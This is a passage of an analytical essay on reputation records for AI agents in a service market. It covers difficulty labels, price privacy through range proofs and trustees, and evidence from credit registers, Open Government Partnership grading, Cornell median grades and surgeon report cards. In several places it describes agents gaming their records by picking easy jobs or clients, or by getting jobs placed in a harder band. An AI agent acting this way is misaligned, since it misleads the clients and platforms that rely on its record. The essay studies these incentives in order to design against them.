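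The test of Bazaar used 90 days of purchases in five categories on eBay's British site, almost 8.9 million purchases. Bazaar would have flagged over £164,000 worth of sales that later received negative feedback. Buyers also complain about late or damaged goods, so this figure doesn't measure how much fraud Bazaar would have prevented. Bazaar's limit on a new sale adds up past sales, so a hundred $50 sales to the same buyer would allow a $5,000 one. A limit based on the largest single past sale would be stricter.

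Even private answers can reveal a limit to a rival who asks enough questions. By posing as a client and halving the range with each question, the rival could narrow a limit between $0 and $10,000 to within about $10 in ten questions. The platform can prevent this by rounding the limit to a band, or by answering only clients who have put down money for a real job.

### Letting someone else hold the prices

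Most of these labels require someone who knows the prices and can keep them secret. Lenders have dealt with a similar problem in credit registers, and European competition law gives some guidance on what lenders may share.

In the late 1990s, a Spanish company, Asnef-Equifax, asked for permission to run a register that would show lenders borrowers' missed payments, outstanding balances, collateral and guarantees. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, argued that this meant exchanging business secrets. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 23 November 2006* (2006) held that such a register doesn't in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register doesn't let anyone identify the lenders, and all lenders have access on equal terms. The Court reasoned that the register makes it easier to predict whether a borrower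 will repay, but not what a rival lender will do.

An agent log can't copy this arrangement exactly, because a credit register names the borrower and hides the lenders, who compete with each other. In a market for agents, the party with the record is itself one of the competing sellers. The record would be useless without that seller's name, so the log has to hide the seller's prices instead. The condition about concentration applies more directly, since labels are riskiest where few agents offer a service.

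The European Commission recommends that firms sharing sensitive data use an independent trustee, and that each firm see only its own data and combined figures for the others. A platform could be the trustee for agents. But the Commission also warns that firms can collude through a platform, and that a third party may itself be liable for passing on sensitive information.

Outsiders also struggle to check a trustee's work when the underlying figures are secret. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged in a complaint that Dun & Bradstreet's reports on small and mid-sized businesses, including their payment records, were in many instances incorrect or incomplete. An agent should at least be able to see and dispute its own entries.

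### Proving a band without showing the number

A log with no trusted operator could use *range proofs*, which show that a number lies between two limits without revealing it. The agent first seals the price by combining it with a random number in a formula that nobody can feasibly reverse. The result looks random, but anyone can still add sealed numbers together, or subtract a known amount from one, without opening them.

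Suppose the sealed price is $640 and the agent wants to prove that it lies between $100 and $1,000. In one common method, it does this in four steps:

1. It works out how far the price is from each limit: 640 − 100 = 540, and 1,000 − 640 = 360. If neither number is negative, the price is inside the band.
2. It writes each number as ten binary digits. For example, 540 is 1000011100, which means 512 + 16 + 8 + 4.
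3. It seals each digit separately and attaches a proof that the digit is either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
4. Anyone can now multiply the sealed digits by 512, 256, 128 and so on, add them up, and check that the total matches the sealed price minus 100. The same check works for the other limit.

Ten binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 1,023. If the price were really $60, the first subtraction would give −40, which no combination of digits would match. The same technique can show that a contract is smaller than an earlier one, or that a bond is at least 10% of the price.

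Chishti and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs, which include range proofs, take extra computing power. They also mention adding random noise to the data, which weakens the evidence. Noise of up to 0.02 in either direction would help hide a score's rise from 0.960 to 0.968, but could also hide a small breach.

A range proof covers only the number someone sealed. It can't show that a client paid that amount, that the client was independent, or that the job existed. An owner with two wallets can seal $5,000, prove that it lies between $1,000 and $10,000, and pay nothing. Requiring both parties to sign doesn't prevent this, because the owner controls both wallets. Range proofs would therefore add little to today's agent registries, where, as Zhang and colleagues note, feedback almost never comes with proof of payment.

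Tying the sealed number to a real payment helps, but the owner can arrange for the money to come back to them. A 5% platform fee would make a sham $5,000 contract cost $250, which may be enough to discourage padding. The fee amount would have to stay private, or a rival could multiply it by 20 to find the price. A genuine price may also have little to do with the temptation to break the commitment, as in the software job with payment on delivery.

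### Choosing a label

No single label serves every reader, and the best choice depends on what the reader has to decide.

| What the reader wants to know | Best label | What a rival could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Whether keeping a past commitment took honesty | Tenfold band for the gain from breach, minus any bond | A rough range for the price, if the client paid in advance |
| Whether a new job is too big a step for the agent | Private comparison with the largest job it has kept, counting open jobs | Very little, unless it can ask repeatedly |
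| Whether the client would get its money back | Size of the bond, to compare with the client's own loss | A rough range for the price, if bonds come in standard sizes |
| How bad an earlier breach was | Band for the loss, which the client declared in advance | Usually little about the price |
| Which of many agents most often fail on large jobs | Value-weighted score in whole percentages | The rough size of some contracts, after a first breach |

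If a log has room for only one label, it should probably be the band for the gain, because readers can use it to make a rough version of the comparison in the second row. An agent with 20 kept commitments in the $10–$100 band has shown little about how it would behave with $5,000 to gain. Where only three or four agents sell the same standard service, even that band may reveal too much, and the platform should publish no stakes label and offer only the private comparison.

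## How agents respond when difficulty is published

Most of the calculations so far show what an observer can learn from an agent's work when that work is fixed. But agents can read the difficulty labels too, and may take different work once they know how others will judge it. A record is meant both to describe agents accurately and to give them a reason to perform, and a change that helps with one can hurt the other.

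Suppose observers know nothing about an agent and think it has a 50% chance of being reliable. In the running example, one broken hard commitment lowers their estimate to 17%. If they have a detailed file that puts the agent at 99%, the same failure lowers it only to 95%. The file describes the agent better, but it also means the agent loses much less from one careless failure.

### Lenders who share only defaults

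In *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device*, Padilla and Pagano (1999) model this problem in credit markets. Borrowers take one loan in each of two periods. Able borrowers can make their projects more likely to succeed by putting in effort beforehand, while the rest always default. By the second period, each bank has learned which of its own customers are able, but rival banks know only what that bank tells them. Because banks compete for new customers, they only break even over the two periods.

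Suppose 80% of borrowers are able, their projects succeed 80% of the time, and lending $100 costs a bank $100. A successful project brings in $300. A failed one brings in nothing, so the bank gets nothing back. An able borrower then faces these bills, payable only if the project succeeds:

| What banks tell one another | First loan | Second loan, if the first was repaid | Second loan, after a default |
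|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $125 | $156.25 | $156.25 |
| Who defaulted | $125 | $125 | $281.25 |
| Who is able | $156.25 | $125 | $125 |

A bank that knows a borrower is able can charge $125, because it will collect 80% of the time. A rival without that information has to charge $156.25, because only 64% of all borrowers repay.

If banks share records of defaults, they know that anyone who repaid is able, because the other borrowers always default. Out of 100 borrowers, 36 default, of whom 20 always do and 16 are able but were unlucky. A rival bank can't tell these two groups apart and would expect only about 36% of the defaulters to repay a second loan, so it would have to charge $281.25. The borrower's own bank knows who was unlucky, but it has no reason to charge much less than the rival would.

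An able borrower therefore saves $156.25 on the second bill by not defaulting on the first, or $125 on average, since the second project may fail. If banks share nothing, or share who is able, a default on the first bill doesn't change the second. Borrowers still want their projects to succeed, because they keep what is left of the $300, but they have less reason to try. An extra percentage point in the chance of success is worth about $4.44 to them when banks share only defaults and $3.19 otherwise. More effort means fewer defaults, so banks can charge less.

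The difference in effort arises because unlucky borrowers pay for a default that their own bank knows was bad luck. Cheaper credit doesn't explain it, since the able borrower's average total bill is $281.25 in all three cases. The penalty for default can even lead borrowers to put more effort into avoiding it than that is worth. Padilla and Pagano show that banks can sometimes correct this by also revealing the ability of a random share of able borrowers. In the example, revealing half of them would cut the average reward for avoiding default from $125 to $62.50.

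The result depends on several assumptions. Ability is fixed, and full sharing reveals it perfectly, so a default adds no information. Borrowers who aren't able can't improve. The two economists compare the best outcome under each arrangement, although there is always another in which banks expect no effort and nobody lends. They also assume that competition removes the banks' profits in advance. In a 1997 paper without that assumption, they found that sharing information about borrowers' quality *increases* effort, because it stops banks from overcharging customers whom no rival can assess.

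A log that shares only defaults is a binary record, so this is a serious argument for publishing less. But every borrower in the model takes the same $100 loan, so nobody can protect their reputation by borrowing $5 instead. Agents that choose their own commitments can protect theirs by choosing easy ones. The fear of a "broken" entry, which makes borrowers in the model work harder, might therefore only make agents stick to easy tasks.

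The extra information in the model is also about the borrower rather than the loan. The model is therefore a better argument against publishing an agent's private test scores than against labeling its jobs by difficulty, because an observer who knows that a job was hard still has to learn from the outcome how good the agent is.

### Governments that chose their own promises

The Open Government Partnership is a group of governments that promise reforms such as publishing budgets or the names of companies' real owners. Each government writes a plan, usually for two years, and independent reviewers report on whether it did what it promised.

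Many early promises made under the Open Government Partnership (OGP) had little value. Falla Lopez (2021), in *OGP Vital Signs*, describes cosmetic website redesigns and promises that governments had already kept before their plans began. More than half of the first-round promises would have had minimal effect. Foti, in *Open Government Partnership (OGP) by the Numbers*, examined plans from 35 countries that joined in the second wave and found that only 36% of the promises in the average plan were new.

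The partnership had its reviewers grade how much of each promise the government had completed and whether the promise's potential impact was none, minor, moderate or transformative. They judged impact against the country's starting point, so the grade is closer to a measure of depth than of difficulty. Foti notes that the same promise about record-keeping would probably have a different impact in Honduras than in Jordan.

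Reviewers also gave a star to promises that were specific, relevant to open government, at least moderately ambitious and substantially complete. A quarter of second-wave promises earned one. In 2015 they began to require a "transformative" grade. Stars then became rare, and Open Government Partnership's *Beyond the Basics* puts the share of starred promises at 5% of the first 1,800.

By 2021, governments had become better at writing promises that people could check, but they weren't promising more. The share of promises that were verifiable had risen to 96% and the share that were relevant to 93%, but only 7% were potentially transformative. The share graded moderate or transformative had fallen from 55% in the mid-2010s to 41%, although Falla Lopez found that the fall wasn't statistically significant.

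The grades seem to describe the promises fairly well. After adjusting for other factors, plans made up entirely of ambitious promises had 33% more strong early results than plans with none. The same body judged both ambition and results, which may exaggerate the link, but the grades were probably more useful as a description than as an incentive.

There is little evidence that governments avoided ambitious promises for fear of breaking them. Falla Lopez found no clear relationship between a plan's ambition and its completion rate, and completion didn't rise as ambition fell. Vossler and Foti (2018), in *When More Is More*, found only a small gap between transformative promises and others. By the end of their 2014–16 plans, governments had at least substantially completed 48% of the transformative promises and 54% of the rest. However, governments may have made ambitious promises only where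 they expected to deliver, so the gap could be wider if they made more of them.

Falla Lopez thinks the stricter star rule may also have made reviewers more reluctant to grade anything "transformative", so part of the fall in top grades may be unrelated to the promises. This wouldn't explain why "moderate" grades fell as well. An agent platform that gives a bonus for hard jobs should watch for similar changes in grading, because whoever labels a job as hard is under pressure when the label carries a reward.

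Reviewers grade a promise as written, so a government can also raise its grade by rewording the promise without changing the reform. Vossler and Foti calculated that only 11% of promises were specific, relevant and ambitious enough to qualify for a star, so no more than that could have earned one even if governments had completed every promise. They advised governments to work on wording and design, which would be much less work than completing every eligible promise. The advice is sensible, since a clear promise is easier to check. But stars missed some of the best results. Of 792 promises, 57 earned stars and 20 had outstanding early results, and five of those 20 had no star.

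Potential impact also doesn't measure how hard a promise is to keep. A government can choose a transformative law that its parliament already supports and get the same grade as a government that has to work for every vote.

Vossler and Foti also found that only about a third of starred promises were fully complete. A government could earn a star for building an audit system even if it never published the audits. Vossler and Foti recommended grading ambition and completion separately, or dropping the stars. The reviewers introduced a new way of assessing ambition in 2021.

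### Students who could see the grades first

Cornell University tried to make grades more informative, but it gave the information to the wrong people first. In 1996 its Faculty Senate voted to publish each course's median grade online and on students' transcripts. An employer would then see that a B− in a course with a median of C+ may be better than a B+ in a course with a median of A. The faculty hoped this would encourage students to take courses with stricter grading.

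Each course's median grade went online in 1997, but technical problems kept the medians off transcripts for years. Students could look up which courses gave high grades, while employers reading a transcript still saw only the student's own grades.

Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, studied more than 800,000 course enrollments from 1990 to 2004. Before the university published median grades, a course's previous median had no detectable effect on enrollment. Afterward, a median one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, was associated with about 18% more students. Visits to the website averaged 48 a day outside registration periods and 85 to 103 a day during them, which suggests that students were using it to choose courses.

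The 18% figure is for courses above the introductory level that ran once a year and had at least ten students. The effect disappeared when Bar and Zussman added small courses and those that ran every semester, which are more often compulsory. They also acknowledge that a high median may come from good teaching instead of lenient grading. But students' behavior changed suddenly after publication, which is hard to explain unless they cared about the grades or what they thought the grades meant.

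The strongest students seemed less interested in courses with high median grades. In the ten largest departments, a median one grade higher reduced the share of students with admission test scores of at least 1,450 by 4.5 percentage points, from an average of 35%. When weaker candidates move toward easier work in this way, a record that doesn't show difficulty becomes misleading. But Bar and Zussman had usable test scores only from after publication, so they can't tell whether the website caused this sorting.

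A median grade has the same weakness as a failure rate because it depends on who takes the course. A median of A could come from a generous teacher or an exceptional class. A student who knows which course is which can choose the generous teacher, and the transcript will show the same median either way.

Cornell eventually changed who saw its median grades. *Study Finds Median Grade Reports Lead to Inflation* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2007) reported that transcripts would include medians for students entering in 2008. In 2011 the Faculty Senate stopped posting the medians online but kept them on transcripts, according to *University Eliminates Median Grade Reports* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2011). The resolution cited a 2009 article by Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, which *Grade Inflation Evidence from Two Policies* (Conversable Economist, 2014) also discusses.

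This was probably an improvement, since employers need the median to interpret a grade, while students mainly need it to find courses with high medians. It wouldn't necessarily end the problem. Students can compare old transcripts, and *Putting Grades in Context* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2012) shows with a simple model that even policies meant to make grades more informative can affect enrollment in complex ways.

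An agent platform could publish a job's difficulty label only after an agent has accepted the job, so that agents can't use labels to pick easy work. But this would help only if agents couldn't judge the difficulty themselves. An agent that has read the contract often knows more about the job than the platform does, so it would learn little from the label, and hiding the label would mostly inconvenience clients.

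### Surgeons who could choose their patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, so in principle surgeons would not look worse for taking difficult cases.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might still avoid the sickest patients despite risk adjustment. The first is that a surgeon can see things the adjustment misses. Suppose the adjustment records only whether a patient has diabetes, and predicts that 4% of diabetic patients will die. If the true risk is 2% for mild cases and 6% for severe ones, a surgeon who accepts only mild cases will have half as many deaths as expected, while an equally skilled surgeon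 who accepts only severe cases will have 50% more.

The second reason applies even if the adjustment is accurate. Skill probably matters most for very sick patients, so a poor surgeon can look like a good one by operating on healthier people, just as an unreliable agent can look reliable by doing errands. The third reason is chance. Results vary more for sick patients, many surgeons have few cases, and a couple of unlucky deaths can hurt a reputation more than a couple of lucky survivals can help it.

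To test for selection, Dranove and colleagues needed patients whom surgeons hadn't chosen. They used elderly people admitted to a hospital with a heart attack, because in an emergency patients usually go wherever the ambulance takes them. They then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states between 1987 and 1994.

After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than trends in other states predicted. At non-teaching hospitals, their average hospital spending in the year before surgery, a rough measure of how ill they had been, fell by about 17% relative to other states. Heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from an average of 13.1%, but the entire increase was among those who hadn't been in a hospital during the previous year.

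Sicker heart attack patients did worse under the report cards. The share who returned to a hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point. The evidence that deaths rose is weaker, because the increase was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

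The cards did have one useful effect, which was to concentrate sicker heart attack patients in teaching hospitals. This suggests that more of them were reaching hospitals with the skill to treat them. Although surgeons were learning whom to turn away, patients and their doctors may also have learned something from the published rates.

Earlier New York studies had found large improvements in care, but they looked at people who had bypass surgery, and results in that group can improve just because surgeons stop operating on the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues also found fewer deaths among bypass patients when they applied the same approach to their own data. Surveys of doctors are mixed, but in one that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

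A later study by Chen and Meinecke found that public report cards led to both patient selection and better care, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012). The two effects are compatible, since a surgeon can improve at operating and also turn away the sickest patients.

An agent could also choose easier clients within a difficulty band. If "hard" covers every payroll move, an agent can accept a company with five employees and decline one with 5,000, though both jobs count the same. More bands would narrow the choice, but the agent will usually still know something that the grader doesn't. As in the heart attack comparison, a platform could follow every client who asks for a payroll move, including those whom agents decline. If the agents' records improve while more of those clients end up with unpaid staff,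 the agents are probably choosing easier clients.

### Newcomers and honest failures

In Padilla and Pagano's model, a newcomer pays $125 for a first loan if banks share nothing and $156.25 if they share which borrowers are able. A bank will lose money on new customers to profit from the good ones later, but only if it can keep what it learns from its rivals. Able borrowers get the extra money back on the second loan, but some may never get a first one. With the figures used here, banks that share nothing will lend if able borrowers have at least a 37.5% chance of success, but banks that share which borrowers are able require about 42%.

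A client that tries an unknown agent is in a similar position to the bank. The client accepts the risk of a bad first job partly because it may discover a good agent before anyone else does. If every other client can immediately see from the log how good the agent is, the first client has less reason to take the risk.

Difficulty labels could help newcomers, because a few kept commitments labeled "hard" can outweigh a rival's long record of easy ones. But the first hard job is difficult to get, because clients that can see who has done hard work will tend to hire those agents again. Newcomers may therefore need some jobs that the platform assigns at random or pays for as tests.

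Difficulty labels don't automatically protect agents that fail honestly. In the running example, a failure hurts an agent's reputation about as much when observers know the job was hard as when they know only that everyone gets a random mix of hard and easy work. The label helps a reliable agent mainly because observers give it more credit for its successes.

Some work is so difficult that even good agents usually fail. Suppose reliable agents succeed at a kind of research job 30% of the time and unreliable agents 10% of the time. A reliable agent that takes ten of these jobs can expect to complete three, which should multiply the odds that it is reliable by about 4.6. If the log's "hard" band includes both research and payroll moves, observers will instead divide those odds by about 13,000, so no agent that cares about its record would take the work.

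A separate band for very difficult jobs would fix this, but agents would then want their ordinary hard jobs placed in it. A success there triples the odds instead of multiplying them by 1.8, and a failure lowers them by only about a fifth, so the agent benefits from the misplacement whether it succeeds or fails. A platform can detect this misplacement in time by checking how often agents succeed. If they complete 80% of the jobs in a band where even reliable agents should complete 30%, most of those jobs belong in a lower band.
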